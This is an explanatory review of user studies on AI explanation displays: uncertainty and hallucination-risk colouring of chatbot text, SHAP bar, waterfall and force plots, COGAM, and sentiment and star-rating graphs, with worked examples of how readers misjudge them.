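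The shading didn't improve accuracy, probably because it raised agreement with right and wrong answers by similar amounts. Agreement rose from 82.7% to 88.6% when the AI was right and from 51.7% to 57.3% when it was wrong. With equal numbers of right and wrong answers, the gain and loss in accuracy nearly cancel out.

Marking doubtful words may have made people more willing to agree because most of the text stayed pale. *SpanUQ* warns that readers may assume someone has checked whatever isn't highlighted, and Villavicencio and colleagues note that models are often overconfident even when they are wrong. The study can't show whether this is the reason, because the displays differed in how the researchers produced and drew the scores, and in how much text each score covered. The researchers defend these differences as reflecting how such scores work in practice.

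In Bo and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, uncertainty colouring made people more sceptical. The 400 participants answered two logic questions from a law school admission test, saw advice from GPT-4o, and answered again. They also estimated the number of chickpeas or jellybeans in two jars. One group received plain advice, and another saw the same advice with a disclaimer telling them to verify it. A third group saw advice with improbable words coloured red and pink. The last group got an implicit answer, an argument that supported an answer without stating it.

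The results for the logic questions cover only cases where a person's first answer differed from the advice:

| Advice | Followed right advice | Did not follow wrong advice | Right-to-wrong ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 66% | 44% | 1.17 |
| With disclaimer | 71% | 56% | 1.62 |
| With uncertain words coloured | 52% | 62% | 1.35 |
| With implicit answer | 58% | 63% | 1.54 |

The ratio compares how often people followed right and wrong advice, so 1 would mean that they couldn't tell the two apart. Colour reduced overreliance from 56% to 38%. People also followed right advice less often, but that drop wasn't statistically significant, so colour may have done less harm than the table suggests. Only the disclaimer significantly improved the ratio, though not in the jar task. Bo and colleagues suspect that people would learn to ignore the disclaimer over time.

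In the jar task, colour had no clear effect on overreliance, and fewer people fully adopted good advice when it was coloured (30%) than when it was plain (47%). People took longer with coloured advice in both tasks and rated it lower than plain advice for accuracy, helpfulness and how confident it made them.

These participants could do little about a red word, because they couldn't ask the chatbot anything and the researchers had told them not to consult outside sources. A bad argument also tends to fail in the step from one sentence to the next, so a shaded word may be nowhere near the flaw. In Spatharioti and colleagues' study, by contrast, the red item was a measurement that people could query again in a few seconds.

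### Colour that links the answer to the question

Nguyen and colleagues tested Highlighted Chain of Thought with 63 students, who each judged whether ten answers to arithmetic or reading questions were correct. Half the answers were right and half were wrong. One group saw the answers with facts coloured, and the other saw the same answers without colour. Students could not use scratch paper and had up to two minutes per question.

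| | Coloured facts | Plain text |
|---|---|---|
| Average time per answer | 47.3 seconds | 62.4 seconds |
| Right answers judged correctly | 84.5% | 78.8% |
| Wrong answers judged correctly | 54.8% | 72.2% |

With colour, people were about 24% faster and somewhat better at recognising right answers, but barely better than chance at recognising wrong ones.

Some of the answers that fooled people show why. One question asked how many field goals a kicker made in the last quarter of an American football game. The passage mentioned three, from 46, 19 and 37 yards, but the model left the 37-yard goal uncoloured and answered "two". A reader who checked the coloured facts would have found them in the passage, but nothing would have drawn attention to the missing goal. In another answer, the model used the right numbers from the question but calculated 17 times 241 as 4,100 instead of 4,097.

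The handling of timeouts may have exaggerated the differences. If someone ran out of time, the researchers recorded them as having judged the answer "incorrect". This counted as a correct judgement if the answer was wrong and a mistake if it was right. The plain-text group was slower and so probably ran out of time more often. Individual scores also varied a lot, with standard deviations of 20 to 30 percentage points.

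If the percentages hold up, whether the colour helps overall depends on how often the model is right. Let $m$ be that share. People do equally well with and without colour when

$$84.48m + 54.83(1-m) = 78.82m + 72.21(1-m)$$

This simplifies to $5.66m = 17.38(1-m)$, so $m$ is about 0.75. Colour increases the share of answers that people judge correctly when the model's accuracy is above that level, and reduces it when the accuracy is lower. With a model that is right 90% of the time, people would judge 81.5% of answers correctly with colour and 78.2% without it. With a model that is right 60% of the time, they would judge 72.6% correctly with colour and 76.2% without it.

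Nguyen and colleagues used the same formula and estimated an average gain of 3.3 percentage points across 17 sets of test questions. Their estimate was negative for a set of questions about spatial relations, which the models answered correctly only 59% to 72% of the time even with highlighting.

Colour can improve people's overall accuracy and still lead them to accept more wrong answers. Out of 100 answers from the model that is right 90% of the time, people would reject about 14 right answers with colour and 19 without it. They would accept about 4.5 wrong answers with colour and 2.8 without it. If accepting a wrong answer does more than about three times as much harm as rejecting a right one, plain text is better even at 90%. Colour may therefore be worth having for a homework question, but probably not for a drug dose.

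### When colour takes the place of checking

In a more recent experiment (Kamei, Sakata and colleagues, 2026, *The Performance-Perception Gap in Hallucination-Risk Visualization*), 12 people used a chatbot's answers to complete a quiz about fictional companies. They could open independent company documents at any time to check the answers. GPT-5 had compared each sentence of the answers with those documents, and the software coloured any that the documents contradicted or did not support.

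Quiz accuracy was 78.1% with plain text, 84.4% with one colour for both problems, 87.5% with a separate colour for each, and 86.9% with the two colours plus a written explanation. All three coloured versions clearly beat plain text, but the differences among them could be due to chance.

People opened the documents about 12 times per 20 answers with two colours and 9 times when they also had explanations. The evidence for this difference is weak ($p = 0.06$), and people may not have read every document they opened. Some said the explanations saved them effort or let them answer immediately. Participants tended to rank the version with explanations as the most useful, although it didn't measurably improve accuracy over two colours alone.

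GPT-5's labels were unusually accurate in this study. Of the 123 sentences it flagged, 104 had a problem, and the documents supported all 482 sentences it left unmarked. But the researchers had used the same model to plant the errors, and errors that arise naturally may be harder to find. Quiz accuracy was 78.6% for answers whose labels the researchers had deliberately switched, compared with 90.0% for answers with unswitched labels. The questions were different, so their difficulty could explain part of the gap.

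Villavicencio and colleagues found stronger signs that a display can replace checking. With the scored diagram, web searches fell from 34% to 25% and link clicks from 56% to 32% compared with plain text. The researchers report these as shares of questions, but a confidence interval for link clicks reaches 103%, so the click figures may be average numbers of clicks. One person who saw the diagram explained not checking by saying, "I found the AI tool to summarize all key information". The researchers suggest that the diagram let people judge reliability without outside help. If so, people didn't judge it any better, since they were no more accurate than with plain text.

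Links to outside sources seem to affect people's reliance on a chatbot differently from explanations written by the model. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) tested both with 308 people in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*. Explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers, whereas clickable sources made them rely more on right answers and less on wrong ones.

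Colour therefore seems most likely to help readers decide what to check when it marks a specific claim, tends to fall on real errors, and comes with a quick way to look the claim up somewhere other than the same model. Readers are more likely to rely on the display instead of checking when they can take it as a verdict, either because an explanation seems to make checking unnecessary or because unmarked text looks approved.

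Colouring everything calls for caution. Green did no obvious harm in Spatharioti and colleagues' experiment, where the wrong figures were mostly red, but in a tool that gives false figures a high probability, it would encourage readers to skip the figures they most need to check. Participants in *Facilitating Human-LLM Collaboration through Factuality Scores and Source Attributions* (2024) preferred a version that coloured every phrase by how factual it was, but the researchers had made up the scores, so the study can't show whether such colouring helps people find errors.

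## Bar charts, waterfall plots and force plots of what drove a prediction

A model that prices houses or scores loan applications usually works from a table of numbers, so there are no words to colour. Designers tend to draw a bar for each feature instead, as some of the text displays did for each word. The bar lengths often come from SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations), a method Lundberg and Lee introduced in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017).

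### How SHAP divides up a prediction

SHAP is one of the attribution methods whose scores, or contributions, add up to the gap between a prediction and a reference. Its reference is the base value, the average of the model's predictions:

$$\text{prediction} = \text{base value} + \phi_1 + \phi_2 + \dots + \phi_n$$

Suppose a model predicts house prices in thousands of dollars, and its average prediction is 22.5. For one invented house, the number of rooms adds 4.0, the local crime rate subtracts 2.5 and the pupil–teacher ratio in local schools adds 1.0:

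$$22.5 + 4.0 - 2.5 + 1.0 = 25.0$$

To see where the contributions come from, imagine revealing the features to the model one at a time and recording how its average prediction changes. The changes can depend on the order:

| What the model knows about the house | Average prediction |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 22.5 |
| Rooms only | 27.5 |
| Crime rate only | 21.0 |
| Rooms and crime rate | 24.0 |

Revealing the rooms first adds 5.0, but revealing them after the crime rate adds only 3.0, because extra rooms raise this model's prediction less where crime is high. SHAP takes the average, 4.0. The crime rate subtracts 3.5 or 1.5 depending on the order, an average of 2.5, and the pupil–teacher ratio adds 1.0 in any order. Three features have only six possible orders, but twelve have about 479 million, so software usually estimates the averages or uses a shortcut that suits the type of model.

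Lundberg and Lee proved that only one way of dividing a prediction among features has three properties they considered desirable. The contributions must add up to the prediction, a missing feature must get nothing, and a feature's contribution must not fall if the model changes to depend on it more. SHAP, which is based on this method, still needs assumptions because most models can't run with a feature missing. The software has to average over values the feature might have had, and the result depends on whether it treats the features as related to each other.

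### The same numbers drawn three ways

The three common charts of SHAP values draw the same contributions in different places:

| Feature | Contribution | Bar chart | Waterfall plot | Force plot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rooms | +4.0 | 0 to 4.0 | 22.5 to 26.5 | 21.0 to 25.0 |
| Crime rate | −2.5 | 0 to −2.5 | 26.5 to 24.0 | 27.5 to 25.0 |
| Pupil–teacher ratio | +1.0 | 0 to 1.0 | 24.0 to 25.0 | 20.0 to 21.0 |

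In a bar chart, every bar starts at zero, with positive contributions on the right and negative ones on the left. Readers can rank the features easily, but they can't see the base value or the prediction unless the designer prints them.

A waterfall plot starts at the base value, and each bar begins where the previous one ended, so readers can follow the sum from 22.5 to 25.0. But the bars no longer share a baseline, so readers must compare contributions by length, which people judge less accurately than position. The plot also implies that features were added in a particular order, although SHAP averages over all orders.

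A force plot puts all the contributions to a prediction on one horizontal line. In SHAP's own version, the red bars push right, the blue bars push left, and they meet at the prediction. The plot is compact, and readers can quickly see that the upward push (5.0) is twice the downward push (2.5). But they can easily mistake its outer ends, at 20.0 and 27.5, for a range of likely prices.

### What readers understood

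In *Evaluating the utility of feature importance visualizations in SHAP*, Collaris, Liang and colleagues (2026) expected the extra information in waterfall and force plots to help people. They tested this in two online experiments with 546 participants, all with at least a bachelor's degree.

The 267 people in the first experiment saw charts explaining how a model used 12 features to predict house prices in Boston. Each person used two of the three chart types, each for a different house, and answered nine questions per chart. Two questions were about which features mattered most, four about whether features had a positive or negative effect, and three about how contributions add up.

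The percentages below come from converting the researchers' regression coefficients. They are estimates for a typical participant, averaged over whether the chart came first or second.

| Chart | Importance | Direction | Additivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bar chart | 87% | 44% | 49% |
| Waterfall plot | 88% | 47% | 56% |
| Force plot | 77% | 44% | 40% |

Bar charts and waterfall plots did about equally well, even on additivity, which waterfall plots are designed to show. Collaris and colleagues suggest that the mental effort of reading a waterfall plot may have cancelled out its benefit. Some questions may also not have needed a waterfall plot. One asked for the combined effect of two features, which readers can find in any of the charts by adding the two contributions.

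People did worse on importance and additivity with force plots, mainly when they saw force plots first. Those who had already used a bar chart or waterfall plot did better, perhaps because they had learned from it what to look for. People also took longer to answer importance questions with force plots, and found them less informative than bar charts. This could be because the force plot was the only one of the three laid out horizontally.

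In the second experiment, 279 new participants used redesigned waterfall and force plots. The waterfall plot now ran from top to bottom, and the force plot showed positive contributions on the right, as in a bar chart. Neither change clearly helped. The redesigned force plot no longer seemed to perform much worse than the other charts, but there was only weak evidence that the redesign had improved it. Collaris and colleagues recommend avoiding force plots and tentatively favour bar charts. People did no better with bar charts than with waterfall plots, so the main reason to prefer bar charts is that they are simpler.

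Personal characteristics made little difference. In the combined data, people who said they knew more about AI did slightly worse, and familiarity with charts had no substantial effect. The researchers conclude that their advice applies to everyone, which seems too broad for a sample of graduates. Their measure of "cognitive skills" asked whether people enjoy hard thinking, with statements such as "I would prefer complex to simple problems", rather than testing how well they think.

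The low scores on direction and additivity are partly due to the questions. One asked for the smallest set of features that would lift the price above a certain amount, and 52% of participants would have got it right if the set hadn't needed to be the smallest. Another asked what would happen to the predicted price if a feature increased. Dropping both questions didn't change the comparison between the charts, but people's answers to the second one suggest a problem with all three charts.

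### Would changing the feature change the prediction?

The correct answer to that question was "You cannot tell", but 91% of participants expected the price to rise or fall. A SHAP contribution compares a feature's current value with what is typical, so it doesn't show what would happen if that value changed.

The difference is easiest to see in a linear model, where each feature has a fixed weight. If the features are independent of each other, Lundberg and Lee's formula for the contribution of feature $i$ is

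$$\phi_i = w_i\,(x_i - \text{average of } x_i)$$

Here $w_i$ is the weight and $x_i$ is the feature's value for this house. Suppose the share of older homes in the neighbourhood contributes −2.5 to the predicted price. It could be that each percentage point lowers the price by 0.1 and the share is 25 points above average, or that each point raises the price by 0.1 and the share is 25 points below average. The bar would be identical in both cases, but a higher share would lower the predicted price in the first and raise it in the second.

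Short bars can also mislead. In the same kind of model, a house with exactly the average number of rooms gets a contribution of zero for rooms, even if one more room would add 4.0 to its price.

Collaris and colleagues suspect that participants used common sense, such as the idea that more crime makes a house cheaper. The experiment can't distinguish people who misread the bar from people who ignored it and relied on what they knew about houses.

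### Has the model found a cause?

Even someone who knows exactly how the model would respond to a change may not know how house prices would respond. The model might predict a lower price for a house in a high-crime area because crime in its data is more common near factories, which buyers dislike. Reducing crime would then raise the model's prediction but might have little effect on the real price.

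*Stable and Faithful Explanations for Knowledge Tracing* (2026) applies SHAP to models of student performance. It avoids describing features as "causal" because a feature may matter to the model only through its correlation with the true cause.

A feature can also get a large contribution without affecting the outcome or even being related to it. *cc-Shapley* (2026) calls such a feature a suppressor. For example, a model might estimate the size of a house from its heating bill and the coldness of the winter. A given bill suggests a smaller house if the winter was colder, so a cold winter gets a negative contribution. Including the temperature improves the estimate because it explains part of the bill, but a reader who took the bar for a cause would wrongly conclude that cold winters make houses smaller.

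### Data scientists misread them too

Training in machine learning doesn't reliably prevent these mistakes. Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020), in *Interpreting Interpretability*, watched 11 data scientists use either SHAP or InterpretML, which draws similar charts for a type of model that is easier to inspect. The researchers had planted problems in the data on people's incomes. For example, they changed the age of 10% of the high earners to 38, which made predicted income jump at that age. Four of the 11 noticed something wrong. One of the others couldn't see why 38 would matter but accepted it because "the explanation clearly shows it". On average, participants found 2.5 of the six problems, yet they rated their confidence in understanding the charts at 5.6 out of 7.

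In a follow-up survey of 197 data scientists, only 5.6% accurately described what the score axis meant on charts of single predictions, and 54.6% didn't understand it at all. The researchers also swapped the feature names on some people's charts, so the least important features appeared most important. These people had less confidence in the model but didn't rate it as less ready for use. One participant with an ordinary SHAP chart took it as a sign that ethnic and gender bias had little effect on the model.

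The observed data scientists also had trouble with force plots. One, trying to work out the size of each contribution, asked, "Am I supposed to have some sort of calipers?"

A year later, *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!* (Chromik, Eiband and colleagues, 2021) found that non-technical users of SHAP-style explanations felt they understood less after researchers examined their understanding. *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword* (2023) looked at how people read too much into explanations that are easy to understand.

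### Telling readers what a chart can't answer

*Explanation Navigator*, a more recent paper, looks at how to correct these misreadings. Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026) interviewed nine people without machine learning training about a model that scored applications for a higher credit card limit. All nine could use a SHAP bar chart to say which features mattered most and whether each had raised or lowered the score. But four also used the bars to predict what would happen if a feature increased. One said of three features with negative contributions that "their values were low and we need to increase them".

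The researchers then showed participants the SHAP chart with two other explanations, one of which did answer the what-if question. This didn't reliably help. People tended to settle on a favourite chart and use the others to confirm what they already thought. A chatbot that answered their questions with a more suitable chart didn't reliably correct them either, because it never told them what was wrong with their reading of the SHAP chart.

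Xuan and colleagues therefore built a chatbot that first explains why the current chart can't answer a question and then shows one that can. They tested it with 316 people, about half of whom saw SHAP charts. Everyone answered ten questions about new applicants without the chatbot's help. The people with SHAP charts scored as follows:

| What people had used beforehand | Correct answers |
|---|---|
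| Chart with a short note | 49.3% |
| Chatbot that explained the chart's limits | 61.5% |
| Chatbot that also showed a suitable chart | 76.0% |

The right answer to six of the ten questions was "cannot tell from this explanation", so someone who always chose it would have scored 60%. Some of the gain may come from people learning to choose that option more often, although this can't explain the 76% by itself. The chatbot groups also spent about 16 minutes on the study, compared with 10 for the group without one.

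### Counting what the reader has to take in

A curve that plots predicted price against the number of rooms shows how the prediction would change if a house had more or fewer rooms, but twelve such curves are a lot to read. Abdul and colleagues designed COGAM, their 2020 method based on counting visual chunks, to manage that reading effort.

COGAM starts with a model that adds up one curve per feature. It then simplifies the explanation by smoothing some curves, replacing others with a single slope drawn as a bar, and dropping the least informative features. This usually reduces reading effort and the model's accuracy. The software tries many combinations and calculates the accuracy and estimated effort of each, so a designer can pick a compromise.

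The effort estimate is a weighted count:

$$\text{effort} \propto C + \alpha L + \beta B$$

$C$ is the number of chunks in the curves, $L$ is the number of straight-line graphs and $B$ is the number of bars. To set the weights, the researchers timed 305 people as each studied one of 27 versions of the display for a memory test. A straight-line graph counted as 1.83 curve chunks. It is surprising that a straight line should take more effort than a piece of curve, and the researchers suggest this is because people take in several pieces of a curve together.

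The paper gives bars a weight of 0.686, but this seems to compare a bar with a straight-line graph instead of a curve chunk. The paper's coefficients, 0.048 for a bar and 0.039 for a curve chunk, give a weight of about 1.2. At that weight, two curves with four chunks each and five bars would take about as much effort as twelve bars. The count is only a rough guide, since even with age and memory accuracy included, the full statistical model explained about a third of the variation in reading time (on a logarithmic scale).

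The researchers then tested bars, curves and a mixture of the two on 398 people, again using house prices. The mixture the researchers chose had about the same accuracy as the curves and about the same estimated effort as the bars. People read the mixture about as quickly as the bars and faster than the curves, and they remembered it better than the curves. But when they had to say how much the price would change if a feature changed, they made the smallest errors with the curves, larger errors with the mixture and the largest with the bars.

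COGAM's bars contain the answer to that question, unlike SHAP's. A COGAM bar of 4.0 for rooms means that each extra room adds 4.0 to the predicted price. A SHAP bar of the same length means that the number of rooms in this particular house raised its predicted price by 4.0. Even with the more suitable bars, some people struggled with the multiplication or with negative values. The participants were also better chart readers than most, because the researchers admitted only people who scored at least 80% on a chart-reading test. Most of the 1,858 people who attempted the survey didn't get through.

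## Sentiment graphs: turning opinions into bars and percentages

Unlike a SHAP chart, which explains one prediction, a sentiment graph sums up hundreds or thousands. Software labels each review or comment as positive or negative, counts the labels and draws the totals as bars, a percentage or a line over time. A manager with 300 hotel reviews can see at a glance that 80% of the comments about rooms are favourable. But the graph doesn't show how well the labels match the guests' opinions.

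### From reviews to bars

Hernandez-Bocanegra and Ziegler (2021), in *Effects of interactivity and presentation on review-based explanations for recommendations*, built a typical system of this kind for hotels. They sorted the sentences in TripAdvisor reviews by feature, such as the staff or the bathroom, and labelled each one positive or negative. The system then showed users the percentages of positive and negative comments about each feature, though every step in this process loses some information.

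The first loss comes from who writes the reviews. Ocean (2023), in *Weighting ratings*, cites research showing that very satisfied and very dissatisfied customers are the most likely to post reviews, and an estimate that about 10% of products on Amazon have manipulated reviews. Honest reviewers also differ in how strict they are. According to *The Good, the Bad and the Picky*, experienced users of two film-rating platforms gave lower ratings than novices to more than 98% of films. Because experienced users also tended to watch better films, those films' average ratings were too low. Correcting for this reversed the order of more than 8% of the pairs of films compared.

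An average can also mislead readers whose tastes differ from the reviewers'. *Beyond the Stars* (Bohren, Hakimov and Santos-Pinto, 2026) reports an online experiment in which overall ratings raised people's earnings when everyone valued the products alike. When tastes differed, the ratings left average earnings unchanged but shifted earnings towards whichever type of consumer the early ratings happened to favour. A hotel graph that combines reviews from business travellers and families could have the same problem.

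Next, the software has to identify what each text is about. Hernandez-Bocanegra and Ziegler used ten features, and their model classified each sentence by its main one. "The room was spotless but the staff ignored us" mentions two features but would count towards only one. If the model chose the room, the graph would omit the complaint about the staff.

The positive or negative label then leaves out how strong the opinion was. "The room was fine" and "the best room I've ever slept in" each add one to the positive bar. That difference can matter commercially, since the emotional intensity of reviews predicted restaurant bookings better than star ratings did, according to Kellogg Insight, the research magazine of Northwestern University's business school. A mixed opinion has to be counted as positive or negative unless the designer adds a third category. Sarcasm can reverse the label, since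 a model that gives too much weight to "great" might label "Great, another cold shower" positive.

On test sentences, Hernandez-Bocanegra and Ziegler's models had F-scores of 0.84 for identifying the feature a sentence was about and 0.94 for telling positive from negative. An F-score combines the share of relevant sentences a model finds with the share of its picks that are right, and 1 is perfect. If those were plain accuracy figures and the errors were independent, both labels would be right for about 79% of sentences. Both models were versions of BERT, an early language model, and current ones may well do better.

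The percentages in a sentiment graph depend on what the software counts. If it counts sentences, a guest who writes six sentences about breakfast has six times the influence of a guest who writes one. If it counts reviews, each guest has the same influence, but the software must give a single label to a review that praises the room and complains about the staff.

A bar that shows only a percentage omits the number of comments, so 8 favourable comments out of 10 look the same as 400 out of 500. On a line graph, chance variation in a small sample can look like a real change. Suppose that in any month 80% of a hotel's guests are satisfied, and ten random guests post reviews. In about one month in eight, the line would fall to 60% or lower even though nothing at the hotel had changed.

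### How labelling errors move the bars

Labelling errors don't simply cancel out. If $p$ is the true share of positive texts, the graph shows

$$\text{shown share} = p \times a + (1 - p) \times b$$

where $a$ is the share of positive texts that the model labels correctly and $b$ is the share of negative texts that it wrongly labels positive. Suppose $a$ is 90% and $b$ is 20%. For a hotel with only 20% positive reviews, the correctly labelled positives contribute 18 percentage points and the wrongly labelled negatives 16, so the graph shows 34%.

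| True positive share | Share on the graph |
|---|---|
| 20% | 34% |
| 50% | 55% |
| 80% | 76% |
| 95% | 86.5% |

This model makes bad hotels look better and very good hotels look worse. The two errors balance only when the true share is about 67%. It also shrinks differences between hotels to 70% of their real size, so two hotels 60 points apart appear 42 points apart.

Sentiment bars rank sets of reviews in the right order as long as the model's error rates are the same for each set, but the rates may differ. If 40% of one hotel's reviews are positive, and the model mislabels 10% of positive reviews and 20% of negative ones, the hotel's bar shows 48% positive. A second hotel has only 35% positive reviews, but its guests are more sarcastic, so the model mislabels 30% of the negative ones. Its bar shows 51%, higher than the first hotel's even though a smaller share of its reviews is positive.

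Errors can create false trends too. If a software update halves the share of negative reviews that the model mislabels, from 20% to 10%, the hotel with 20% positive reviews drops from 34% to 26% on the graph. A manager might look for a cause at the hotel, although the software update produced the entire eight-point fall.

Collecting more reviews doesn't help, because the errors grow in step with the total. A designer can instead have people label a sample of the reviews, estimate $a$ and $b$ from it, and work backwards:

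$$p = \frac{\text{shown share} - b}{a - b}$$

With the original rates, a bar at 34% corrects to (0.34 − 0.20) / 0.70, or 20%. The correction is only as accurate as the estimates of the two rates, and a single accuracy figure or F-score isn't enough to calculate those rates.

### Two hotels with the same average

Even if every label is right, readers may misjudge the graph. Here are two invented hotels with 100 ratings each:

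| | Hotel A | Hotel B |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings | 60 five-star, 40 two-star | 80 four-star, 20 three-star |
| Average | 3.8 | 3.8 |
| Positive ratings minus negative ratings | 20 | 80 |

The last row treats three stars as neutral. Someone who mainly notices how far the good ratings outnumber the bad ones will think Hotel B is rated much higher, although the averages are equal.

*Seeing Stars* (Fisher, Newman and Dhar, 2018) found evidence in ten studies that people separate positive ratings from negative ones but don't distinguish enough between four and five stars, or between one and two. The paper calls this the binary bias. As a result, the balance of positive and negative ratings strongly influenced how people evaluated products and what they decided to buy. The paper also tested several other explanations, including that particular bars caught people's eye, and concluded that these didn't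 account for the effect.

A traveller who wants to avoid an awful stay has good reason to choose Hotel B, which has no two-star ratings. The choice is a mistake if the traveller believes that B has the higher average.

The bias extends beyond stars and charts to written claims. The Association for Psychological Science's *Binary Bias Distorts How We Integrate Information* describes six studies of it by Matthew Fisher and Frank Keil. In one, 605 people read 17 claims on a topic, such as that a medication made hunger "2 times more likely" or "4 times less likely", and then summed up the evidence. They went by the number of claims on each side, treating strong and weak claims alike, and were also influenced by the first claim they read. In other studies, the bias appeared with bar charts, pie charts, dot plots and verbal descriptions, so replacing a sentiment graph with a paragraph might not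 remove it.

A graph of positive and negative shares builds the same simplification into the data. Hotel A would show 60% positive. Hotel B would show 80% if the designer counted three-star ratings as negative, and 100% if the designer left them out. Readers could have calculated from the original star ratings that the two hotels had the same average, but they can't calculate the averages from these percentages.

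Ocean later ran two experiments in which people judged the quality of ten products or services from their ratings, then estimated how much weight they gave to each number of stars. The dividing line was two stars. People treated anything higher as a broadly similar sign of good quality, while one-star ratings seriously lowered their judgements. The average still influenced their judgements most. Removing the one-star and five-star ratings without changing the average made no significant difference overall, and neither did flagging suspicious ratings or telling people about fake reviews.

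### When the longest bar takes over

Lu, Yuan and colleagues (2022), in *Histogram Distortion Bias in Consumer Choices*, offer a different account of how people misread rating charts. They propose that readers give too much weight to the longest bars, whether those bars stand for good ratings or bad ones. If $p_i$ is the share of ratings at a given level, the weight a reader gives to that level is

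$$w_i = \frac{p_i + \lambda p_i^2}{\sum_j \left(p_j + \lambda p_j^2\right)}$$

$\lambda$ measures how strongly long bars attract attention. When $\lambda$ is zero, readers see the true shares. Squaring increases the weight of long bars more than that of short ones, and the denominator makes the weights add up to 1.

This account ranks the two invented hotels in the opposite order from the binary bias. Lu and colleagues use a $\lambda$ of 5 as an illustration. At that value, Hotel A's five-star bar gets a weight of 67% instead of 60%, and its ratings seem to average 4.0. Hotel B's four-star bar gets 91% instead of 80%, and its ratings seem to average 3.9. Hotel A looks better at any positive $\lambda$.

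To test the idea, the researchers mostly showed people pairs of ten-star charts for imaginary films and asked which film they would watch. In the first experiment, the two films in each pair had the same average and spread of ratings. Of 101 people, 70 chose the film the formula favoured in one pair, and 66 did so in the other.

Another experiment is harder to explain with the binary bias. Both films had 35% of their ratings at nine stars. One film's other ratings were spread evenly from four to eight stars, and the other's were all at six. The averages were equal, and 125 of 202 people chose the film with the spread-out ratings. The researchers then moved the shared 35% from nine stars to three in both charts, and 127 of the same 202 people chose the other film. Subtracting negative ratings from positive ones can't produce this switch if the dividing line stays in the same place, because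 moving the shared bar changes both films' totals by the same amount. The formula can produce it because the long bar at six stars was below the average in the first pair, where it counted against the film, and above the average in the second, where it counted in the film's favour.

But long bars can't explain the binary bias that Fisher and Keil found in verbal descriptions. Perhaps both tendencies exist, and their relative strength depends on the chart.

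The distortion can be large enough that people choose a plainly worse option. In one pair of films, for any number of stars, the second film had at least as large a share of ratings at or above that number as the first. Yet 170 of 302 people (56%) chose the first.

Lu and colleagues also asked 203 people to estimate the averages directly. The mean estimate was 6.42 for a film with a true average of 5.2, and 5.54 for a film with a true average of 5.8. The chart led people to reverse the order of the films and overestimate the first film's average by more than a full star.

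The effect on choices was limited. People still tended to prefer the film with the flattering shape when its average was 0.1 lower than the other film's. At a gap of 0.2, the preference was mostly unclear. At 0.4, people chose the film with the higher average in three of four comparisons and were about evenly split in the fourth.

The people who estimated averages weren't shown the true ones. Printing the average beside the bars is a safeguard, and Ocean's finding that people rely heavily on averages gives some reason to expect it to work. A sentiment graph could similarly show a measure of how strong the opinions are next to the positive and negative shares.

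The University of Arkansas' *How Reviews Are Displayed Matters With Online Shopping* reports that the marketing researcher Javad Mousavi found people responded more positively to ratings in simple bar graphs than to bars drawn as proportions of a whole. A seller and a buyer might therefore want different charts of the same ratings.

### Part-filled stars and yes-or-no scores

Many sites reduce the ratings to a row of stars, which introduces another error. Deepak Sirwani and two colleagues compared stars with numerals in 12 experiments. According to the American Marketing Association's *Consumers Perceive Star Ratings to Be Higher than Numerals*, people read fractional star ratings as about 0.12 points too high and fractional numerals as about 0.05 points too low. A hotel rated 3.5 would seem to be rated 3.62 in stars and 3.45 in numerals.

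According to the researchers, people mentally complete a part-filled star, which pulls their judgement up towards the next whole number. When they see a numeral, they focus on the first digit, which pulls their judgement down. Axios' *Why there are so many star ratings* gives an example with moons instead of stars. About 70% of people said "2.5 moons" was around two, but 80% said a picture of two and a half moons was around three.

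Designers can reduce the overestimation of star ratings by drawing the last star's whole outline and filling in part of it. Many sites instead cut the star off where the rating ends, which leaves an outline that people mentally complete. Sirwani reports in *A small difference in how ratings are displayed can unintentionally mislead consumers* that showing the whole outline reduced the overestimate by 86%, which would bring an error of 0.12 down to about 0.02.

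For ratings ending in 0.75, people would pay significantly more for a product if the colour filled three-quarters of the star's width rather than three-quarters of its area, according to UBC Sauder, the business school where Sirwani works. This may be because a star's points are thin, so filling a regular five-pointed star from the left to 75% of its width covers about 91% of its area.

Products seem to appeal to people less when ratings are shown as bars rather than stars. *Stars versus Bars* (Jia, Wan and Zheng, 2023) reports 30 experiments with almost 18,000 participants in total, in which people preferred products more when the rating appeared in stars or other non-rectangular shapes than in rectangles.

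A positive-or-negative score avoids part-filled shapes but depends on where the designer divides the ratings. *Binary Binning* (2026) compared how people judged products from a five-point scale and from a two-way scale. Products seemed better on the two-way scale when the ratings were split at the midpoint, and equally good on both scales only when fours and fives counted as positive and lower ratings as negative.

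Readers can't easily work out the original ratings from such a split. When people guessed the five-point ratings behind a two-way score, they didn't allow for the higher dividing line unless the scale labelled four as neutral. Someone who sees "80% positive" may therefore imagine different ratings from the ones that produced it.

The study looked at ratings given by people, so it isn't direct evidence about AI labels. But a sentiment model also needs a dividing line. If it labels every review that scores above 50% as positive, lukewarm reviews will count as praise, and the product may look better than it would on a finer scale. Some designers add a neutral category, which gives readers more information but means the designer has to choose two dividing lines.

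### Text, tables and bar charts for hotel opinions

These experiments show how people misread ratings, but not whether they would do better with words. In 2021, Hernandez-Bocanegra and Ziegler compared sentences, tables and bar charts as ways to present the percentages of positive and negative opinions about hotels. In their study, 170 people looked through 30 recommended hotels, picked one for a holiday, and then rated the system and its explanations from 1 to 5.

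| Average rating | Text | Table | Bar chart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of the explanations | 3.98 | 4.10 | 4.07 |
| Understood why the system recommended the hotels | 4.14 | 4.11 | 3.91 |
| System helped them choose | 3.95 | 4.05 | 4.04 |
| Trust in the system | 3.91 | 3.99 | 3.97 |

Format had no significant main effect on any of these ratings. People who described themselves as intuitive decision-makers seemed more satisfied with bar charts than with text, but that result was no longer significant after correcting for the number of tests.

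Two earlier experiments in *Explaining Review-Based Recommendations* (Hernandez-Bocanegra and Ziegler, 2020) had similar results. In the first, 150 people were assigned to see either bar charts or tables, and there was no significant difference in how they rated the explanations or the system. In the second, 35 people saw both formats and rated how easy each was to understand. Bar charts averaged 3.84 and tables 3.76, which was not a clear difference. People who said they made decisions carefully and systematically tended to prefer the tables. A workshop paper on the first experiment, *Argumentative explanations for recommendations*, calls the table condition "text", so it is easy to mistake the study for a comparison of charts with sentences.

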